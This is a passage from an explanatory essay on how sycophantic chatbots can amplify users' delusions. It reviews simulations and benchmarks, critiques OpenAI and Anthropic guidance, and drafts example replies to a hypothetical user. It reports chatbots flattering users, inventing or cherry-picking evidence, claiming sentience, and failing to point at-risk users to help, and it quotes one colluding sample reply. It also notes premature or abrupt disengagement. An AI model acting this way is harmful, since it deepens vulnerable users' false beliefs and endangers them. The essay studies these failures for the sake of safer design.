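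The user's next message expresses the strengthened belief, and the loop continues. Dohnány and colleagues simulated this by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows that a chatbot's replies adapt to paranoid text, but not how a real employee would react, because a model played the employee.

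### Why a rational person could be misled

It is tempting to think that only a gullible or ill person could be caught in such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea with a mathematical model. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. They made these assumptions:

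- A claim is either true or false, and the user starts out undecided, at 50%.
- In each round, the user voices an opinion. The chance of voicing the false one equals the user's current belief in it.
- The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence and reports on one. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
- With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
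- The user assumes that every report is honest and randomly picked.

Suppose Daniel is undecided about whether the trails carry messages, so his odds are 1 to 1. He says that they might, and the chatbot reports something that supports him. If the chatbot were reporting honestly, the chance of a supporting report would be 3/5 if the messages were real and 2/5 if they were not. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies his odds by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5), and his belief rises to 60% (1.5/2.5). A second supporting report raises it to 69%, and a fifth to 88%. Each opposing report cancels one supporting report. Once the supporting reports lead by 12, his odds are about 130 to 1 (1.5^12), and he is more than 99% sure that the trails carry messages, although they do not.

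This would rarely happen with an honest chatbot, because only 40% of its reports would support the falsehood, whatever Daniel thought. If the chatbot flatters him in half of its replies (π = 0.5), the share of reports supporting the falsehood becomes 0.5*p* + 0.2, where *p* is his current belief in it. That is 45% while he is undecided, 50% after a single supporting report, and 65% once he is 90% convinced. A few early reports that happen to support the falsehood can therefore push the rest of the conversation towards it.

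Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered. The rate was clearly higher than with an honest chatbot even when only one reply in ten was flattering.

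Real chatbots probably exceed that level, though estimates vary. Chandra and colleagues take a range of 50% to 70% from a 2025 test called SycEval. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) cites the same test for a rate of about 15%, which counts only the cases where a model gave in to the user and ended up wrong.

Two obvious remedies helped in the simulations, but neither was enough. The first stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence, but the chatbot could still choose which true fact to report. With two facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance (1 − (3/5)²) that at least one supports the falsehood. Checking links and quotations would not catch this, because every fact the chatbot reported would be real.

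The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might flatter. The user then estimated how often it did so. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the flattery became obvious and the user discounted it. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, some risk remained, probably because a one-sided choice of true facts is harder to notice than made-up facts. They also mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot of flattery, but his delusion kept growing.

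The starting belief of 50% makes the delusion easier to develop. Someone who gave the idea a 1% chance would need 23 more supporting reports than opposing ones to become 99% sure, and would voice the idea only once in a hundred rounds, so the loop would hardly start. The model is therefore better at explaining how a suspicion grows than where it came from. This fits the hospital cases, most of which looked like an existing illness being amplified.

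The simulated user also gets information only from the chatbot. Most people have friends and family who would object, although isolated people may not. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, according to Dohnány and colleagues, so they might need far fewer than 12 supporting reports.

### Early tests

Au Yeung and colleagues created psychosis-bench, one of the first tests of how chatbots respond to delusions. They wrote 16 conversations, each with 12 user messages, in which a delusion grows until the user proposes to act on it. The user states the delusion openly in half of the conversations and hides it behind innocent-sounding requests in the rest. Another model scored each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for amplifying it.

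Eight models averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26, followed by GPT-5 with 0.42, while GPT-4o scored 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. Scores were worse when the user hid the delusion. The models suggested professional or social support in only 37% of the replies where the researchers looked for it.

The models agreed most with grandiose delusions, with an average of 1.13. They agreed least with delusions of reference, in which ordinary things seem to carry personal messages, with an average of 0.66. This is consistent with training that rewards praise, since grandiose beliefs, unlike suspicions, invite praise, but the conversations also differed in other ways. Daniel's idea about the trails is closer to a delusion of reference. In conversations involving delusions of reference, the models suggested support less than once on average, out of six opportunities.

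For a study that *JAMA Psychiatry* published in March 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis, such as suspicion, grandiosity or disorganized thought, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style (Psychiatric News Alert, *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, 2026). They sent each message once to the free version of ChatGPT, to GPT-4o and to the paid version of GPT-5. The test took place in August 2025, according to their data set, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025). Clinicians rated each reply as appropriate, somewhat appropriate or inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it.

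All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. For the free version, NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* reports an odds ratio of about 26 for a less appropriate rating (95% confidence interval 12 to 54). Psychiatric News Alert reports 43, which is within that interval. The reported ratio for the paid GPT-5 is eight or nine.

These odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities, as in the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. If 10% of ordinary messages received a poor reply, the odds would be 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 26 would make the odds for psychotic messages 26 to 9, which is a probability of 74%. Poor replies would then be about seven times as likely, which is still a serious failure.

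Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not differ statistically, but on psychosis-bench, GPT-5's score was less than half of GPT-4o's. The two tests may have measured different things. Shen and colleagues used a single rating for whether a reply recognized the problem, avoided reinforcing it, conveyed urgency and offered resources. A reply that neither endorsed the delusion nor noticed the danger could do fairly well on psychosis-bench but get a poor rating from the clinicians.

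### When the delusion develops slowly

Jutla also thinks single messages may understate the problem, because many of the known cases involved very long conversations. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day. On the first day, the simulated user is stressed by remote work and asks whether companies might be tracking his data. On the third, he has slept badly and keeps thinking about being watched. By the tenth, he asks whether people like him are targets of a coordinated effort, and over the next three days he begins to suspect that it is influencing his friends, coworkers and family. Many of the early questions are reasonable, since companies do track people, so the warning sign is how his questions progress over the days.

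Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem. The table shows the day some of the models reached each of three milestones.

| | First raised a mental health problem | Began to do so consistently | First advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | Never |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never | Never |
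| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | Never | 29 |

In each of these pairs, the newer model raised the problem sooner. Claude Sonnet 4's result is surprising because it had the best score on psychosis-bench. Evidently, a good score on a short test doesn't guarantee that a model will do well in a long conversation. In psychosis-bench, a delusion developed within 12 messages and ended in a plan of action, whereas here the user's thinking changed a little each day while the model kept answering his questions about technology.

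Sterna and colleagues describe four patterns of failure:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 raised a mental health problem and advised the user to step away on day three, which they call premature.
- The two GPT-5.1 models recognized the problem but went on presenting themselves as the user's helper.
- Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognized it late or inconsistently.
- Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognized it and engaged more and more deeply with the user's ideas.

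The first two patterns depend on a clinical judgement about when a chatbot should speak up and whether it should withdraw. The study could not test which choice is better for the user, because the script was fixed and his messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. Each model also went through the script only once, so another run might give somewhat different dates.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) also used one long conversation, in which the user comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They tested five models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116, and human raters scored the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro formed a high-risk group. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better, according to 404 Media. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were recent models, so a recent release doesn't guarantee safety either.

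### Replaying the conversations of people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from real conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, shared by 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm from using chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly or, in some cases, had tried to discourage harm. They gave each model they tested the transcript up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They scored and discarded that reply, then moved on to the user's next message in the original transcript.

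GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 behaviours. Four of these make up a "delusional" category: endorsing a delusion, bringing in metaphysical themes, misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient, and misrepresenting what it can do. The rate for this category was 86.2% in the original transcripts and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

That comparison exaggerates the progress because the researchers picked the stretches where the original replies were worst. When they reran GPT-4o on the same stretches, its rate was 50.3%. The fair comparison is therefore between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the replay left out. This could explain part of the gap between the original and repeated GPT-4o replies, and it would mean that DelusionEval underestimates the risk in ordinary use.

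| Share of replies that did this | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a delusion | 18.5% | 36.7% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 23.6% | 45.1% | 6.7% | 22.3% | 33.3% | 49.1% |
| Misrepresented the chatbot as sentient | 18.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
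| Expressed romantic interest | 35.2% | 50.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 71.9% |
| Discouraged self-harm | 16.6% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.4 almost stopped endorsing delusions outright. Most of its remaining 15.6% comes from metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41% of the relevant replies and are less clearly harmful. But even a small rate matters in a long conversation. If each reply independently had a 1.2% chance of endorsing a delusion, there would be about a 70% chance of at least one endorsement in 100 replies (1 − 0.988^100).

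OpenAI's models got worse on most of these behaviours between GPT-4 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o before they improved. Larger models were not reliably safer. When a user recalled promising to make the chatbot feel things, GPT-5.4 replied that the user had made it feel "what it means to be the one who is reset", while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense. Having GPT-5.4 reason more before each reply made no clear difference.

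A model that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe, because it may overlook that the person is in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed delusions in only 9% of replies, but it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6%.

GPT-5.4 did worse when conversations were longer. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when it had only the selected stretch of conversation, and in 41.1% when the researchers also gave it 350 earlier messages. The measure appears to count every reply in a selected stretch, including some that may not have called for a warning, so the increase is more informative than either figure alone.

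Accumulated agreement does not explain the whole effect of conversation length. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four points and lowered the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about the same amount, but had no clear effect on the sycophancy category. Length seems to weaken a model's safeguards in some further way that this analysis could not identify.

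The judge is another source of error. In earlier checks it matched human annotators about four times in five, and the researchers set its thresholds to avoid false alarms, so it probably missed some bad replies. A judge made by OpenAI might also rate OpenAI's models too generously, though it rated GPT-4o poorly. Some of the behaviours it counted are harmless in context. For example, when GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety, the judge counted the reply as positive affirmation, which is part of the sycophancy category.

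Eighteen people cannot represent everyone whom chatbots have harmed, and some contributed far more material than others. But the main comparisons between models had the same direction whichever person the researchers left out. Models released since this test may have quite different rates.

### From replies to beliefs

These tests scored the text of replies and didn't measure their effects on people. They rest on the reasonable assumption that endorsing a delusion is bad for someone who has it, but how bad is unknown. A user might ignore an endorsement, or might find support for a delusion in a neutral answer about how advertising works. DelusionEval also can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have prevented delusions in any of the 18 people, because they never read its replies.

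Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, used simulated users to study the user's side of the conversation. They had GPT-5-nano, a small model, imitate real Reddit users based on five posts from each, and talk to a chatbot for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased over the conversation when the imitated person had often posted in forums about psychosis-like experiences, but stayed level or fell when the person had posted only about subjects such as cooking or engineering.

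Some forums in the first group were for depersonalization or compulsive daydreaming. People with these experiences typically know that what they feel or imagine is not real, so the measure may have counted their descriptions of unreality as delusional language. The simulated users were also language models, which tend to go along with what the conversation has established. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the model simulating the user, whereas a real person might have lost interest, argued back or ended the conversation.

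## How should a model answer someone who may be deluded?

Psychiatrists and therapists faced the problem of what to say to a deluded person long before chatbot developers did. Clinical guidance on psychosis recommends non-collusive empathy, which means acknowledging a person's distress without agreeing with the delusional belief attached to it.

### What clinicians do

Suppose a woman tells a psychiatrist that her neighbours pump gas into her flat at night. If he agrees, a doctor has confirmed her belief, so she might reasonably confront the neighbours and has no reason to accept treatment. If he tells her flatly that there is no gas and that she is ill, she may conclude that he is ignorant or working with the neighbours, and not come back. He could reply without colluding by saying that she must dread going to bed, that he doesn't think there is any gas, and that he would like to hear what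 her nights are like.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of psychiatrists' first meetings with acutely ill patients. The psychiatrists asked what their patients believed and how it affected them, but questioned the truth of the belief only cautiously, because a patient who feels attacked may stop talking. The study describes what psychiatrists do but doesn't prove that it works better than plain disagreement.

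In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis, the therapist and the patient then examine the belief together. A therapist might first ask Daniel when he began to think that the trails carried messages, and what was going on in his life then. Daniel would rate how sure he is, perhaps 40%. They would list other explanations, such as LSD, lack of sleep or coincidence, and look for evidence that could help them choose between the explanations. For a week he might write down every trail he sees, including those that appear when nothing important is happening. If most of them appear at those times, he has found his own reason to doubt the belief, and he may trust it more than a stranger's opinion.

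The therapist would also ask how the belief affects Daniel's life. If he stays up until four watching for trails, he could agree to go to bed at midnight while still unsure about the messages, and he would be better off even if his 40% never changed.

Trials suggest that cognitive behavior therapy (CBT) helps a little with delusions. *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect on delusions?* (Mehl, Werner and Lincoln, 2015) pooled 13 randomized comparisons with usual care. At the end of therapy the effect was 0.27 standard deviations, so the average patient who had CBT did better than about 61% of those who had usual care, compared with 50% if CBT had no effect. The benefit was much the same almost a year later. The difference between CBT and other treatments was only 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Newer trials of therapies aimed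 at specific causes of delusions had clearly larger effects than the older trials, but there were only four of them.

Bias may explain part of even the small effect. Jauhar, McKenna and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive-behavioural therapy for the symptoms of schizophrenia*, pooled results for delusions and hallucinations together. The effect was 0.57 in trials where assessors knew which patients had received CBT, and 0.08 in trials where they did not.

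We should not expect similar results from a chatbot. In these trials a trained person delivered the therapy, and NICE, which writes England's treatment guidelines, recommends at least 16 sessions. A therapist can see that a question has frightened Daniel, drop it, and come back to it the following week. A chatbot may get to reply only once before he closes the window, and he can ask other chatbots the same question until one agrees with him. A chatbot can reasonably use a therapist's manner and some of the questions, but its main job is to avoid strengthening the belief while he finds a person to talk to.

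### The same distress, with and without a delusion

When a chatbot responds badly to someone who is both deluded and suicidal, the cause could be the delusion or a general weakness in responding to suicidal people. Earlier tests could not distinguish between the two, so Aquilina and colleagues simulated each conversation in two versions, one with a delusion and one with only the distress.

Researchers gathered 40 published accounts of people whose delusions had grown in conversation with chatbots, including that of Ms. A, who searched for her dead brother. Claude Opus 4.6 combined details from different accounts to create 30 fictional people. Ten believed they had an intimate bond with the chatbot, eleven that the AI was conscious or godlike, and nine that they had a divine mission or had discovered hidden truths. One is a 22-year-old barista in Portland whose relationship has just ended.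 Her case has two versions, only one of which is delusional. She has stopped eating proper meals in both, but in the delusional version she explains that she doesn't need food because the AI fills her up emotionally.

Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, played these people in conversations of 16 turns. Each conversation began with small talk that was the same in both versions. The user then showed mild distress, and later distress that interfered with daily life. In the last four turns, the user hinted at self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. The researchers varied how quickly the distress built up, but this made no difference on average. They generated 4,200 conversations in all, using six models. A further model judged whether each reply endorsed the delusion, enabled harm or pointed the user to help, and human annotators mostly agreed with its judgements.

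GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at least partly endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) did so in 53% to 61%.

The smaller models also offered help less often when the user was deluded. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B pointed the user to help in 37.2% of its replies when there was no delusion, but in only 8.3% when there was. Qwen3-30B-A3B offered help at least once in the final phase of 37% of the distress-only conversations and 11% of the delusional ones. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B instead offered help more often to deluded users.

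Across all six models, a delusion raised the odds that a model would offer help by a factor of 1.62 while the user's distress was mild. In the final phase, when the user was in the most danger, a delusion lowered the odds to about 0.63 times what they were without one (1.62 × 0.39).

Aquilina and colleagues argue that the weaker models detected the distress but didn't act on it. When instructed to rate the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as at least moderate in 94% to 100% of the final messages without a delusion and 88% to 99% of those with one. This is good evidence that models can detect distress despite a delusion when instructed to rate it. But every one of those messages came from a user in distress, so a model that rated all messages as at least moderately distressed would also have scored 100%. The models also may not have detected the distress without the instruction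 to rate it.

### Sympathy is not the main problem

When open models validated a user's feelings, they often also endorsed the delusion or enabled harm. This happened in 73% to 81% of validating replies in the delusional conversations, compared with 28% to 38% in the distress-only versions. One might conclude that chatbots should be colder to deluded users.

Aquilina and colleagues found that long runs of emotional validation went with fewer offers of help whether or not the user was deluded. Long runs of accepting the user's assumptions, by contrast, went with slightly more offers of help in the distress-only conversations (a correlation of 0.26) and fewer in the delusional ones (−0.44).

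Their explanation is that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt". Suppose a chatbot has accepted for ten turns that it is a god guiding the user to a higher life. If the user then talks about leaving the body behind, the chatbot would have to contradict its earlier replies to give a crisis line number instead of continuing the story. This is plausible and fits how earlier replies shape later ones in real transcripts. But a correlation can't establish it, because a model that is generally poor at handling delusions would both accept more premises and offer less help.

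A model can reject a deluded user's premise and still be kind, as GPT-5.5 did. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe, but the judge scored it as more dismissive of the user's emotions (0.71 against 0.38 for GPT-5.5, on a scale from 0 to 2). The size of this difference is uncertain because human annotators agreed poorly about which replies were dismissive (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Claude Haiku 4.5 also offered help early, in 67% of its replies at the first sign of mild distress from a deluded user. Sterna and colleagues had called the same model premature in their 30-day test.

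The simulated users limit what one can conclude about real ones. In the delusional version, the user had instructions to answer any agreement with excitement or deeper conviction, and never to challenge the chatbot's claims about itself. The distress-only user had no such instructions. Some of the difference between the versions may therefore come from the user repeatedly rewarding the chatbot's agreement with enthusiasm. None of the 30 users had a persecutory delusion or one connected with drugs, so the test did not cover anyone much like Daniel.

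### Which instructions made the weaker models safer

Aquilina and colleagues then tried to fix the four open models without retraining them. In most attempts, the model performed an extra step before each reply and received the result as part of its instructions.

| Extra step or instruction | Endorsing delusions | Pointing to help, in all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's distress | No clear change | More often |
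| Assess distress, then recommend how to reply | No clear change | More often |
| Assess whether the user is deluded | No clear change | No clear change |
| Assess delusion, then recommend how to reply | Less often | More often |
| Recommend how to reply, with no assessment | No clear change | No clear change |
| Summarize the conversation | Somewhat more often | Less often |
| Follow a fixed safety instruction | No clear change | More often |

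Asking a model to think about the user's distress cut the odds of a more harmful reply by 64% (odds ratio 0.36) when users were only distressed, but left them almost unchanged when users were deluded (odds ratio about 0.97, from 0.36 × 2.69). In one example, the model correctly identified the distress and still wrote a reply that enabled passive self-harm.

Endorsement of delusions clearly fell only when the model both assessed the delusion and recommended a response. Even then, the models offered help less often to deluded users than to others. Recommending a response without assessing the delusion had no effect, perhaps because a model that has not recognized a delusion recommends a reply to the wrong problem. The method also depends on the model's judgement of who is deluded, and some of these models judged this badly.

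The result for summaries matters for products that carry notes from one conversation to the next. The note "the user receives messages through visual trails" restates the delusion as fact, while "the user has begun to suspect that visual trails carry messages" records the same history without presenting the belief as true. Aquilina and colleagues did not test different wordings, but a company could do so cheaply.

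In all these comparisons, it is also hard to say how much any single reply improved, because the simulated user reacted to each reply and conversations that began identically soon differed. A model with better instructions may have faced an easier user later on because its early replies had gone well. That would be a benefit in real use too.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania in October 2025, and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in August 2026.

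The October 2025 version gives its guidance mostly through examples. In one, a user remarks, without seeming upset, that television newscasters can read his thoughts. In the approved reply, the model mentions that minds can find meaning in coincidences, then asks whether there have been times when he was thinking of something and the newscasters did not mention it. In another, the same belief is causing the user stress, and he asks why the newscasters might be targeting him. The model expresses sympathy rather than offering reasons, tells him that such experiences can be a symptom people notice under stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts, with a crisis line in case he feels unsafe.

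The question about times when nothing matched could come from a CBT session. The opening of that reply, "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link", is weaker because someone who believes that newscasters read his thoughts could take it as confirmation, and nothing in the reply states that they can't. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* accepts most of OpenAI's preferred behaviour on these topics, but doubts that it is much better than the behaviour OpenAI wants to avoid. That criticism is fair for the calmer example but seems too harsh for the stressed user, where the reply OpenAI rejects includes invented claims about hidden microphones and satellites.

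In another example, about mania, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day, to "connect the final dots". The approved reply leaves out the flights, mentions the lack of sleep and the risk of an impulsive decision, and encourages rest and a conversation with someone trusted. A flight search is harmless for almost everyone, so the model has to judge the request by its context.

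OpenAI also tells its models not to diagnose, not to recommend specific treatments, and never to change or quit a conversation about mental health. A user or a company building on the model can explicitly override these defaults, but not the rule that a model must not undermine the user's relationships with other people.

Anthropic publishes the system prompt of its apps, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid reinforcing beliefs that seem to come from mania, psychosis or dissociation. Claude can "validate the person's emotions without validating false beliefs", and should share its concerns openly. Anthropic asks for more openness than OpenAI's calm example does, because a model could ask the question about newscasters without saying it was worried.

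Anthropic also forbids Claude to name a diagnosis that the person has not raised. Claude could discuss HPPD with Daniel because he asked about it, but it could not volunteer that his short sleep might be mania. The rule keeps Claude from frightening people with a label based on a few lines of text, but Daniel would need the word "mania" to look up the danger or explain it to a doctor. Claude could avoid most of this problem by describing the signs and saying that he should tell a doctor soon about sleeping four hours and feeling full of energy.

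One instruction is harder to apply. When a problem emerges during a conversation, Claude should avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior" and kindly raise its concerns instead. A long review could repeat the delusion, much as the summaries did in Aquilina and colleagues' test. But if a chatbot told Daniel an hour ago that the trails might mean something, he needs to know that it no longer thinks so. One sentence would be enough: "I was wrong to suggest earlier that the trails might mean something."

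Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect its rules. Anthropic's prompt covers only its own website and phone apps, so products that other companies build on Claude may have different instructions. The prompt is also only one influence on the model. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a combination of training and product features for conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would add mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

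### Three replies to Daniel

Suppose Daniel writes again the next night. He has noticed that the trails often come when he is thinking about something important, and he asks what the chatbot makes of that. A colluding reply might read:

> You're picking up on something most people would miss. If the trails come when you're thinking about something important, the timing may not be random. You could write down each one and what was on your mind, and we can look for the pattern together.

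The reply never claims that the messages are real, so a check for outright endorsement might pass it. But it flatters him, treats the timing as significant and gives him a task that will keep him awake. The diary resembles the one a therapist might suggest, except that the therapist would have him record the dull moments too. A confrontational reply might read:

> The trails are not messages. You are having a delusion, which is a symptom of psychosis. Stop looking for meaning in them and see a psychiatrist immediately.

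The opening is true, but the next sentence is probably false, because Daniel is still wondering. Nothing in the reply acknowledges what the past six weeks have been like for him. He might see a psychiatrist because of it, or he might decide not to mention the messages to anyone again. A non-collusive reply might read:

> Six weeks of this on so little sleep sounds exhausting. I don't think the trails carry messages, though I can see why it might feel that way when they seem to come at important moments. LSD can leave people seeing trails for a while, and lack of sleep can make coincidences feel meaningful. How sure are you about the messages right now, and do you also see trails when nothing much is going on? If they ever seem to tell you to do something, I'd ask you not to do it and to tell someone straight away. It would help tonight to put the phone down and rest, even if you can't sleep.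 I'd also like you to see a doctor today or tomorrow, and to tell someone you trust about this before then.

Each sentence has a purpose:

- **"Six weeks of this..."** responds to the static and the lost sleep, which Daniel has described, and leaves the messages out of it. "Sounds" avoids pretending to know how he feels.
- **"I don't think the trails carry messages..."** states the disagreement early and only once. Without it, he could take the sympathy as agreement. The rest of the sentence explains the feeling without calling him foolish.
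- **"LSD can leave people seeing trails..."** gives him other explanations, neither of which involves a sender. "Can" is there because nobody has established that LSD caused his trails.
- **"How sure are you..."** finds out whether he can still doubt the idea, and asks for the moments that don't fit it.
- **"If they ever seem to be telling you to do something..."** deals with the most dangerous possibility, that he obeys an instruction. It applies even if he rejects everything else in the reply.
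- **"For tonight..."** puts rest ahead of the conversation. More sleep may weaken the suspicion, and a longer chat tends to weaken a model's safeguards.
- **"I'd also like you to see a doctor..."** does not require him to agree that the messages are unreal. He can go because of the sleep or the static.

The question about certainty matters because Daniel's messages alone reveal little about his state. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) points out that two people can write similar things while one is settled and flexible and the other is agitated and rigid. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. If Daniel answers that he is about 30% sure and has seen plenty of trails while brushing his teeth, the chatbot can explore that a little further. If he answers that he is certain, more discussion of the evidence will probably turn into an argument, so the chatbot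 should leave the trails alone and talk about his sleep, his safety and who could be with him.

This reply follows clinical principles, but nobody has tested it on people in Daniel's position. It might be too long for him, or the disagreement might come too soon.

### Requests that are hard to answer

#### Decoding the messages

Daniel may come back with a list of times and colours and ask the chatbot to find the pattern. Models are good at finding patterns and will nearly always find one. Suppose he lists 20 trails and compares each with three things on his mind, and each comparison has a 5% chance of seeming to match by luck. He can expect three matches by chance, and the probability of at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.95^60). Any "message" the model found would result from the number of comparisons, but Daniel would take it as confirmation from a machine that the trails can be read.

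The chatbot should therefore decline to decode the list and explain that a list this long will contain apparent matches whatever caused the trails. It can offer to turn his notes into a short record of his sleep and symptoms for a doctor, which uses his work without treating it as a code. If someone brings a crossword or a cipher from a novel, the chatbot should help with it.

#### Role-play

Daniel might instead ask the chatbot to play the sender of the messages as a game. Fiction about hidden messages is harmless for most people, and refusing it to everyone would be tiresome. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it can happily write about fictional characters and that it should not reinforce beliefs that seem to come from psychosis. For Daniel, the second instruction should take priority because he has already said that the messages might be real. A reply from the chatbot as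 the sender would give him new evidence for that suspicion, even if he called it a game.

Ms. A asked for "magical realism energy", a request about style, while she was trying to reach her brother. Her conversation shows that someone can ask for fiction about something they believe is real. When a chatbot can't tell whether a user believes the story, it can ask before it starts. The user may lie or not know, so the chatbot should also drop the role if he begins to make plans based on what the character tells him. It can still offer him a story unrelated to the trails.

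#### A demand for a yes or no

Suppose Daniel loses patience and demands to know whether the trails carry messages, yes or no. A therapist who will see him again next week might put off answering and ask why it matters to him. A chatbot that does this is likely to sound evasive, and someone who is looking for a yes can find one in an evasion. OpenAI's approved reply to the stressed user has this weakness. It tells him "I can't tell you why the newscasters would be singling you out", which leaves open that they are. A better answer to Daniel would be short:

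> No, I don't think they do. I know it may feel different to you, and I'd still like to hear how you're doing.

The best argument against a flat no is that it may end the conversation. But Daniel asked a direct question, and a chatbot that dodges it gives him a reason to distrust the rest of what it tells him.

This works because the chatbot can be nearly certain that visual trails are not messages, but it can't be that certain about every suspicion. If a man asks whether his employer reads his emails, the chatbot should say that many employers can, that it can't tell whether his does, and that the company's policy might settle it. Answering no would be a guess, and if he later learned that his employer does read them, he would have good reason to ignore the chatbot when it doubted something stranger.

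#### When the user gets angry

Any of these answers may lead Daniel to accuse the chatbot of being part of it. Some systems stop abruptly when a conversation becomes alarming, which Morrin compares to a therapist walking out of the room. Psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and on crisis lines a lost connection can interrupt someone who was calming down. Morrin accepts that none of this proves a chatbot does harm by stopping.

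Carrying on indefinitely is also dangerous, because Daniel loses sleep and the chatbot has more chances to slip into agreeing with him. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones had gone wrong. As a compromise, the chatbot could suggest a pause and explain why. It could tell Daniel that it has given its view of the trails and won't keep arguing, that he can come back whenever he likes, and that it would be better to rest or be with someone he trusts for the next few hours.

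Researchers could test whether that works better than a hard stop. Morrin proposes supervised experiments, with consenting participants, that compare ways of disengaging. After each conversation, participants would report how certain they felt, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they were and how strongly they wanted to keep chatting. The researchers would also find out how they slept that night.

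## How can unusual experience be told apart from emerging psychosis?

A reply that suits Daniel could frighten or insult someone who is well. Most people who have strange experiences are not becoming psychotic, so a chatbot that treats every such report as a symptom will usually be wrong.

### The case against over-diagnosis

Psychotic-like experiences are hallucinations and odd beliefs, such as hearing one's name called in an empty house, that are too mild or brief to count as a disorder. *Differential relationship between meditation methods and psychotic-like and mystical experiences* (Palmer, Kadri and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than a quarter of people have had at least one. *Lifetime Prevalence and Correlates of Schizophrenia and Other Psychotic Disorders in Singapore* reports a much lower rate of 5.2% for Singapore and cites an average of 5.8% across 18 countries.

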